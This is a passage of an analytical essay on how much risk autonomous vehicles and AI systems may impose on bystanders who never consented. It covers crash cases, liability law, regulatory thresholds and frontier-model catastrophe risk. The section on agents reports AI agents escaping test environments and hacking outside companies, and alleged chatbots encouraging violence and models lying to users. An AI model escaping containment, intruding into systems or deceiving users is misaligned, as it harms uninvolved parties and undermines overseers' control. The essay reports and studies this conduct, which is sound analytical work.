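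In the second case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a minor crash normally protects passengers and approaching traffic, but here it further injured the pedestrian, who was under the car.

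Weeks before the crash, state regulators had allowed Cruise to expand its service over the objections of San Francisco officials, so even the city's elected representatives had not consented on residents' behalf. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the crash, partly because the state said the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid $1.5 million to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and $500,000 in a criminal case. Both penalties were for incomplete or false reports, not for injuring the pedestrian, who reached a private settlement with the company.

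Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down those companies' driverless programmes. Neither company had a numerical limit on harm to pedestrians that it could have exceeded.

In the third case, the car had a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

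In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla to pay about $43 million of that, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had chosen to use Autopilot and knew he was supposed to watch the road, but a driver who accepts a warning can't waive the rights of people standing at the roadside. McGee's acceptance of the risk did not count against the victims, although his share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed.

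### Bystanders in product liability law

Benavides's family could sue Tesla even though she had bought nothing from it. An important precedent is *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a nearly new car went out of control, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit another car. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other car to sue under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The court wrote that, if anything, "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user" when the injury was foreseeable, because buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable manufacturer.

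That argument is about knowledge and control as much as consent, and it fits robotaxis well because pedestrians can't choose which company's taxis they encounter. But the court gave bystanders the same right to sue as buyers, without adopting a stricter definition of a defect. It didn't say that a failure rate acceptable for buyers might be too high for bystanders, and its ruling concerns compensation after an injury.

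A pedestrian may still have a practical legal advantage over a passenger. Passengers who accept an arbitration clause in a taxi company's app may have to settle their claims outside the courts, while a pedestrian who never used the app has made no such agreement.

### Children near schools and other cases from 2026

In January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

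If that is right, the car reacted better than a good driver, but it may still have been going too fast for a street full of children. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman criticises Waymo's model of an attentive driver because it covers only how the driver responds once a conflict is visible, whereas a careful driver might have slowed down beforehand. If the car doesn't slow down, a passenger in a hurry gains a few seconds, and a child on the pavement bears most of the extra risk.

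Children are also the people most at risk in NHTSA's latest investigation of Waymo. The company recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents would not affect its injury figures, and a regulator who looked only at crash rates would not detect the problem until a car hit a child.

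Two serious crashes last summer resembled the start of the Cruise case. In July, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. In August, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. In both accounts, another driver started the crash. Koopman argues that investigators of such crashes should ask whether the automated car could reasonably have avoided the harm, not who was to blame. That test is fairer to bystanders, whose injuries are just as serious when another driver was mainly at fault.

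Self-driving taxis can harm bystanders without crashing. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, that bystander's death won't appear in the taxi's crash rate.

### Risk transfer

*Risk transfer* happens when a technology makes some people safer and others less safe. A fleet of self-driving cars can reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. In a hypothetical city, for example, total deaths might fall by 20 a year while pedestrian deaths rise by 15.

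Waymo's figures do not show a transfer of risk to pedestrians as a group. About 4 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with about 9 per cent of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, so pedestrians have gained more than the average road user. But the average for pedestrians could conceal a higher risk to a smaller group, such as children getting off school buses or people in wheelchairs.

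More driving could also reduce the benefit. A robotaxi that replaces a private car makes the streets safer for pedestrians, but one that replaces a bus trip may not, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. At Waymo's injury rate, pedestrian injuries would rise only if robotaxis drove more than 13 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. Extra traffic is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit for pedestrians unless robotaxis draw nearly all their passengers from public transport. But if a company's cars hit pedestrians only 20 per cent less often per mile than human drivers do, replacing each human-driven mile with 1.3 robotaxi miles would increase injuries. For this reason, Koopman wants regulators to look at harm per resident as well as per mile.

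### Whether a lower total is enough

Koopman argues that fewer total deaths are necessary for acceptable safety but not sufficient. He imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and yearly road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman doubts that anyone would accept this outcome, despite the excellent average. He calls such patterns *risk hot spots* and considers them especially serious when they affect a vulnerable group.

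Koopman proposes a list of separate conditions that self-driving cars must meet. They must be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven cars, and they must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. Other conditions include obeying the rules of the road and avoiding crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid. A company can't make up for failing one condition by doing very well on another. Koopman rejects simply giving pedestrian deaths extra weight, because a large enough gain for passengers could still outweigh them.

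The opposing argument is that rejecting a safer system leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different dates for introducing automated cars and found that deploying them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety agencies complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

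Koopman's example shows how many lives a strict rule could fail to save. Cars killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so 10,000 child deaths would mean roughly 2,500 more pedestrian deaths a year, but about 32,500 other people would survive. A regulator using cost-benefit analysis would reject the cars only if it counted each additional pedestrian death as more than 13 other deaths, while Koopman's condition would rule them out regardless of the numbers.

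In practice, a regulator would rarely face that choice. Engineers could make the cars in the example slow down near schools and stop at red lights, which would save the children but make trips slightly longer. A rule against risk transfer is easiest to defend when it limits how and where the cars drive rather than banning them. If no such fix existed, banning the cars would mean letting about 13 people die, some of them children, to prevent each additional pedestrian death, and the case for equal treatment would be very strong.

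Koopman's rule also needs a minimum amount of evidence. In the institute's study, Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19 per cent above the human rate, but based on only three crashes. A regulator that treated this as a substantial increase might have stopped a fleet that was in fact safer for cyclists. The more groups a regulator checks, the more likely at least one will look worse off by chance, so it should decide in advance which groups to compare and how much evidence it needs.

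Much of Koopman's argument is also a prediction about what the public will accept. The prediction may be right, but that wouldn't show that the public's reaction was justified. Hansson's argument about fairness gives better moral support for Koopman's rule. He argues that people who gain nothing else from a technology should not face more risk because of it.

### German, British and American rules

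Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. One is that licensing automated cars is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Another covers unavoidable crashes. It bans sacrificing people who did not create the risk and choosing between victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex, but it allows programming that reduces the number of people injured.

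This rule gives uninvolved people priority in a rare emergency, but it doesn't limit how often cars hit them. A car that kills a pedestrian because it failed to detect one has not sacrificed anybody in the commission's sense. A fleet could follow the rule and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. The commission's demand for less harm overall would not necessarily prevent this either, since total harm could fall even if pedestrian deaths rose.

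The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for vehicles entering the market. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one death per 200 million miles. The limit combines deaths inside and outside the vehicles, so a fleet could meet it even if most of the people it killed were pedestrians.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Neither aim refers to particular groups. The draft principles in the 2026 consultation add a rule against a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users. Of these rules, it comes closest to addressing the transfer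 of risk from one group to another.

But "disproportionate" implies that some increase is acceptable, and the draft doesn't specify what the increase should be proportionate to. One minister could call the 15 extra pedestrian deaths in the hypothetical city disproportionate because pedestrians got nothing in return, while another could accept them because 20 lives were saved overall. Koopman's version, which allows no substantial increase, would be clearer.

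Britain also has a separate compensation law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must generally pay the victims directly. A pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, though the payment may be lower if the pedestrian was partly at fault. This is better for victims than a long product liability case, but the Act treats people outside the car the same as passengers.

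American federal regulation relies heavily on action after cars are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own new cars as meeting federal vehicle standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The law protects the public as a whole and sets no separate level of risk for bystanders. Koopman points out that a recall normally requires an identifiable fault. If a company's cars hit more pedestrians than other cars but nobody could say why, there might be no recall.

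Federal reporting rules have at least distinguished between victims. From 2021, companies had to report crashes involving a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user in the same category as deaths and airbag deployments, even if the contact was minor. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025. When Teoh and colleagues published their study in July 2026, no national rule required companies to report mileage, so for most companies, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for any group of road users.

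None of these rules sets a separate number for people outside the car. Junietz and colleagues calculated one for German motorways, but regulators have preferred comparisons with human drivers or general wording about groups. An American regulator who wanted a separate limit would struggle to enforce it with the existing federal reports, which give the worst injury in each crash but not how many people were hurt. The reports also have no field for whether the automated car was occupied, so Jang had to infer this from a question about whether all the passengers were wearing seat belts.

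## Chatbots, agents and frontier models that harm people who never used them

A driverless taxi can only hurt people near it, while a chatbot or other general-purpose AI system can contribute to harm almost anywhere. A user may attack someone after a chatbot encourages the idea. An *AI agent*, which carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, may break into the systems of a company that has no connection with the agent's developer. Many experts fear that *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems, could contribute to a catastrophe that kills people who have never used AI.

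### Violence after conversations with a chatbot

In August 2025, a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother, who had never used it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

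On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and helped them plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. The eight states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

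OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The measures it listed, such as parental controls and break reminders, mainly protect young users and would do little for someone an adult user is planning to attack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

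The states sued under consumer protection laws, which protect bystanders only indirectly. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. If OpenAI described the dangers accurately to every customer, the states would have no grounds for that complaint, but the people those customers might attack would be no safer.

The company can also point out that a person chose to commit the violence. As in the Tesla case, the company can still be liable even if the user is guilty. But it's harder to show that a conversation caused a killing than that a car did, because the attacker might have done the same thing without the chatbot.

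### Choosing a failure rate for a chatbot

A chatbot's failure rate depends heavily on what the number of failures is divided by. Suppose people have 100 billion conversations with a chatbot each year. In 100,000 of these, the user is thinking about attacking a particular person. These come from 10,000 users, who have ten each, and no two users have the same person in mind. The chatbot encourages the violence in one in 100 of these conversations, and one in 100 of those responses contributes to a serious injury. That makes 1,000 failures and ten injured people a year.

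| Measure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Failures per conversation | 1 in 100 million |
| Users considering an attack who receive encouragement at least once | About 1 in 10 |
| Injuries per resident, in a country of 300 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Injuries per person whom a user is thinking of attacking | 1 in 1,000 |

The company could truthfully report one chatbot failure per 100 million conversations. But if one in ten of the injuries were fatal, the people users had in mind would face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, HSE's ceiling for the public. The last row is the most useful for bystanders because it covers the people most exposed.

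It is also the hardest row to measure, because the company that has the conversations usually doesn't know who got hurt, and the police who know about the attack may never see the conversations. Connecting the two would require monitoring users more closely, so they would lose some privacy to protect other people.

A chatbot alleged to have failed to discourage violence may leave fewer victims than no chatbot would, for example if it talks 30 people out of an attack and encourages ten others. The victims of those ten could still object, as people can whenever risk is shifted onto them from others.

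Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the *marginal risk*, meaning the increase in risk that AI causes. They note that it is often unclear what to compare the system with. A response that encourages an attack may add a lot of risk compared with a world without chatbots, but almost none compared with rival chatbots that would have given the same answer. A regulator that wants to protect bystanders should therefore not use competitors' failures as the baseline.

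### Agents that entered other companies' systems

The October suits also accuse OpenAI of creating AI models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company. OpenAI told Fortune that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing else close to the July hack. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked outside systems, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg (December 2026).

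The risk fell on the companies whose systems the agents entered, and potentially on anyone whose data those companies held. None of them had agreed to take part in a test. Computer security has a well-established form of consent, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems within written limits. Without that permission, the same intrusion is normally a crime, so the legally tolerated rate is zero.

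Even if a regulator bans intrusions, any test of a capable agent carries some chance that the agent will escape, so the regulator still has to decide how small that chance must be. If a developer runs ten million tests a year and an agent escapes in one of every five million, there will be two escapes a year. One agent might enter a firm with 50 employees and the other a firm with records on 50 million people, but a count of escapes would treat them as equal. A better limit would account for how many people an escape could affect, as SORA does for drones by including population density.

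An internal test has no outside user. The developer gets the knowledge and perhaps a better product, while the outside company put at risk gets little unless the testing eventually makes agents safer. By Hansson's fairness argument, the developer should not raise that company's risk without giving it something in return. The developer can also reduce the risk by paying to isolate its tests more thoroughly.

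European regulators also took an interest in the incidents. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act protects outsiders less from an agent under test than from a finished product, although the agent is probably more dangerous.

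### Whom the new EU liability directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) entitles any natural person harmed by a defective product to compensation, whether or not they bought or used it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with some exceptions for property and data used professionally.

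The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Someone injured in 2027 by a chatbot released in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the 1985 rules. Because companies update chatbots often, courts may have to decide which version's release date determines the rules that apply.

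The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. That could be very difficult for a bystander who has never seen the conversation or the software, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut that presumption.

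The directive does not set a stricter safety standard for bystanders. Under its recitals, courts should consider the safety that "the public at large" is entitled to expect, not what a particular person expects. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract cannot remove the company's liability to the injured person. So users don't lose protection by accepting a risk in the terms of service.

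Bystanders have one advantage over users in compensation claims, because a court may reduce a payment because the injured person was at fault, but not because somebody else contributed to the harm. If a user ignores the instructions for a defective agent and it deletes family photos belonging to both the user and a neighbour, the user may receive less, but the neighbour can still claim the full loss from the company. Likewise, if a murder victim's family proved that a defect in a chatbot had helped to cause the death, the killer's guilt would not reduce what the chatbot company owed them.

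That proof could be harder still because the directive's recitals say that information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, is not a product. A company might argue that its chatbot's answers are information, and a claimant might reply that the software producing them is defective. The directive does not clearly settle the matter.

It also offers little to the victims of the agent incidents. Companies can't claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could rule out claims over an agent that got out of an internal test. Victims may still have claims under other laws.

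### How researchers derive limits for frontier models

Compensation is no answer to a catastrophe that could leave nobody to pay or receive it, so any limit has to work in advance. Koessler and colleagues describe three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is based on how much computation went into training a model, and a *capability threshold* on what the model can do. A *risk threshold* states directly how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. They consider risk thresholds the most principled but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide matters alone. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds:

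1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Require those safeguards before a model reaches that level.

Regulators in other industries have usually decided what risk is acceptable by copying one another. Many have settled on a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. They agree much less about disasters, and the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

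Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Maritime regulators used aviation companies' revenues to help estimate how much benefit is needed to outweigh a death. Relying on revenue would work poorly for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear as revenue.

Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of the people affected as one possible reason to accept a risk, but they don't propose separate thresholds for people who do and don't consent. Their example of what a threshold might cover combines harm to users with harm caused by malicious actors. They do mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits where the people exposed are in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Many of those people can't easily leave, so the rule gives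 stricter protection to some of the people with the least choice, though it doesn't mention consent.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk as intolerable if it could severely damage public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values. The definition does not depend on whether the victims agreed to the risk, but it covers harm to many people who had no choice, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's discriminatory AI system.

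They recommend generous safety margins and comparisons with a suitable baseline to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk. They don't draw explicit red lines for outcomes, and want many stakeholders to set the thresholds through deliberation. That could give bystanders a voice, but only if the stakeholders include people who neither build nor use the models.

### A numerical limit for cyberattacks

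Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, go furthest towards a number. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. It is lower if the developer restricts access, and can be higher if people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

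Their estimate begins with worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with the $1 billion figure in a Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9).

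Most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative assumptions, and the total includes no benefit from using AI to defend computers. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. Even if defensive AI cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain. The comparison with the Californian figure is also inexact, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and the estimate covers a year's attacks. Anterola and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of their starting estimate.

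The harm in this calculation comes from cyberattacks, so nearly all of it falls on people who did not consent. The calculation gives every dollar of loss equal weight. If a regulator counted these victims' losses three times, the permitted exposure would fall from 1.5 to about 0.5 per cent. This would make the whole limit stricter, because there is no corresponding group of consenting victims who would get a looser one. The $1 billion comes from a legal definition rather than evidence about what victims would accept, so nobody can say whether it already allows for their lack of consent.

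Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any number for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a limit based on how fast AI is improving. That limit doesn't measure harm, so it can't distinguish between groups of victims.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that efforts to govern AI mostly skip Starr's question of what balance of risk and benefit society accepts. That is a fair criticism of the Californian figure. Koessler and colleagues recognise the gap and consider regulators the most legitimate people to fill it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party red lines that trigger a halt would be effective.

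### When everyone is a bystander

People who use a chatbot every day have not agreed to the risk of a global catastrophe, and cancelling their subscriptions wouldn't protect them. Developers' employees and investors come closer to accepting the risk, but they are a tiny share of the people exposed. Almost everyone exposed is like the pedestrian, who never consented, so a voluntary-to-involuntary ratio has almost no consenting group to apply to. A regulator could still borrow a limit from elsewhere, but should choose one set for people who did not consent.

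That choice can decide the result. Forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the probability of the event. A 2 per cent risk spread evenly over 74 years is about 1 in 3,700 a year, which is below HSE's ceiling for workers (1 in 1,000) but above its ceiling for the public (1 in 10,000). A 12 per cent risk is about 1 in 600 a year, which exceeds both.

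If the catastrophe killed only one person in ten, each of these personal risks would be a tenth as large. The lower forecast would then be within both ceilings, and the higher one would be within only the ceiling for workers.

Limits on individual risk are also poorly suited to a disaster that kills everyone at once. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would tolerate nearly a 1 per cent chance of human extinction per century. The limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people are much stricter. Scaling those limits in proportion to 8 billion deaths gives a yearly probability between 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion. No developer could show that a new technology met such a limit.

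Expert estimates do little to narrow this gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures are not estimates of anyone's risk of dying. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

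Limiting each developer's risk would also leave the total risk unlimited. If ten companies each added a one-in-a-million yearly risk, everyone would face a yearly risk of about one in 100,000. Bystanders need a limit on the total, just as people near a spaceport need a limit on the combined risk from a year's launches. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

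### What the public says it would accept

Noetel reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying carries a risk of death of about one in 30 million per flight, and Noetel calculates that expert assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher. But a risk per flight is hard to compare with a risk over decades. Someone who takes ten flights a year until 2100 has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying in a crash, and a 2 per cent risk is still about 800 times higher than that. Airline passengers also choose to fly, so respondents were asking for the level of safety that consenting users get, not a stricter one.

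Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If catastrophe meant that everyone died, a 1 per cent risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. At 40 remaining years each, that is 3.2 billion years of life lost, against almost 160 billion gained from the longer lives. People who refuse are therefore not simply adding up expected years for everyone now alive. Their answers don't show whether they care about future generations, doubt the promised benefits, or think that nobody has the right to take the gamble.

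American polls give different impressions depending on the question. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64 per cent of adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a slight preference for pursuing AI's benefits, and almost half of respondents rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. The results are compatible, since a person can want AI eventually and still want developers to wait.

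Few voters seem to treat the danger as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). They may not think their vote can change the risk, or may not fully believe their own answer, and neither would amount to consent. These explanations are at least as likely as the one Starr might have inferred from their behaviour, that they accept the risk.

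### Whether developers need permission

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a dereliction of duty (Forster, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

1. Developers of frontier models expose everyone to some risk of death.
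2. Hardly anyone has agreed to this risk, and nobody can avoid it.
3. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their agreement unless one can justify it to them.
4. Therefore developers must justify the risk to the people exposed or stop imposing it.

The third premise leaves room for a justification, which it needs in order to avoid banning ordinary driving. Defenders of development can offer several.

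One reply is that everyone shares the benefits. A roulette victim gains nothing, whereas a person exposed to AI risk might gain new medicines, cheaper goods and a longer life. This is a serious point, and on Hansson's view it could override the right not to be exposed. But the benefits have to reach the people who bear the risk, and those people may want different things. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose and has time to wait. No single level of risk suits both, and developers stand to become very rich, so they are badly placed to choose one for them.

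Another reply is that elected governments can give permission on everyone's behalf. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in" (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The signatories evidently think collective permission is possible but that developers don't yet have it. A government that fails to regulate AI has not clearly given permission either. Even an explicit vote in the United States would represent only about 4 per cent of the people exposed. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent them, though some of the governments signing it would not represent their own citizens.

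The strongest reply is that delay also harms people who did not consent to it, such as those who die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed halt would forgo useful capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian control. The forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* counters that humanity faces no looming threat to its survival that only superintelligence could avert, so it has time to be cautious.

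The strength of the delay reply depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. In the Australian survey, 80 per cent supported a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that delay prevents 360 million expected deaths. To match that, advanced AI introduced without the delay would have to save 36 million lives a year from the start, more than half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes. But if the delay cut the risk only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, it would prevent eight million expected deaths, and AI would have to save only 800,000 lives a year. A government asking people to wait should therefore be able to say what safety work the extra time would allow, and a developer asking them to accept the risk now should have to show that waiting would achieve little.

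## Setting separate limits for users and bystanders: a worked example

A robotaxi fleet, unlike a frontier model, has large numbers of both users and bystanders, so a regulator can calculate a limit for each group. This example uses an invented fleet that drives 500 million miles a year in one city. The first two rows of the table are also assumptions.

| | Residents | Riders |
|---|---|---|
| People equally exposed | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
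| Limit on each person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Permitted deaths per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permitted rate | 1 per 500 million miles | 1 per billion miles |

"Residents" means anyone outside a taxi whom it might kill, whether on foot, on a bicycle or in another car. A resident who also rides in the taxis belongs to both groups and has a separate limit for each kind of risk. The number of permitted deaths is the limit per person multiplied by the number of people exposed.

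The voluntary-to-involuntary ratio is ten, yet the fleet may kill twice as many residents as riders:

permitted resident deaths ÷ permitted rider deaths = (residents ÷ riders) ÷ voluntary-to-involuntary ratio = 20 ÷ 10 = 2

The residents' limit is ten times stricter per person than the riders' limit, but it permits twice as many deaths in total because there are 20 times as many residents as riders. The company will reach the residents' limit first if its taxis kill more than two residents for every rider, and the riders' limit first if they kill fewer.

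One in a million sounds strict, but it asks little more of the fleet than ordinary driving does. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo, and killed 7,522 pedestrians, or about 1.2 per 500 million miles. A fleet that killed one pedestrian a year and nobody else outside its cars would meet the residents' limit while being only slightly safer for pedestrians than the average American driver. (Human drivers in a dense city probably kill more pedestrians per mile than the national average, so the real improvement could be larger.)

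Now suppose that some residents have 20 times the average exposure because they live and work on the streets around the main depot. If the regulator applies the limit to the people at greatest risk, as HSE (2025) advises, the company has to reduce the average resident's risk to one in 20 million. Over a million residents, that permits 0.05 deaths a year, or one per 10 billion miles. The result is the same whether ten or ten thousand people live near the depot. Applying the limit to the most exposed residents rather than the average resident lowers the permitted rate by a factor of 20, twice the factor that the regulator allowed for consent.

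Riders' exposure varies too, and a daily commuter may face five times the average rider's risk. But riders decide how often to ride, so a regulator could reasonably limit their risk per trip and leave the yearly total to them.

### Weighting a death and dividing a rate

A regulator could drop the personal limits and count each resident's death as ten deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, but that usually lowers the death rate by much less than a factor of ten.

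Let *r* be the number of residents killed per year, *v* the value of a statistical life, *w* the weight on a resident's death, and *c* a constant that reflects how expensive safety is. Suppose first that safety costs *c*/*r* a year, so that halving the deaths doubles the bill. Then

total cost = *c*/*r* + *wvr*

A small further cut in *r* costs *c*/*r*² per unit and avoids harm worth *wv* per unit. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

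*r* = √(*c* ÷ *wv*)

If a life is worth $10 million and *c* is also 10 million, a weight of one gives one death a year. A weight of ten cuts deaths by a factor of only 3.2, to 0.32 a year, and raises yearly spending on safety from $10 million to about $32 million. To cut deaths tenfold, the regulator would need a weight of 100.

The cost of safety might instead rise more slowly as deaths fall. If it is *c* × ln(1/*r*), each halving of deaths adds the same amount, however safe the fleet already is. The best rate is then *c* ÷ *wv*, and a weight of ten does cut deaths tenfold. If *c* is $5 million, for example, deaths fall from one every two years to one every 20.

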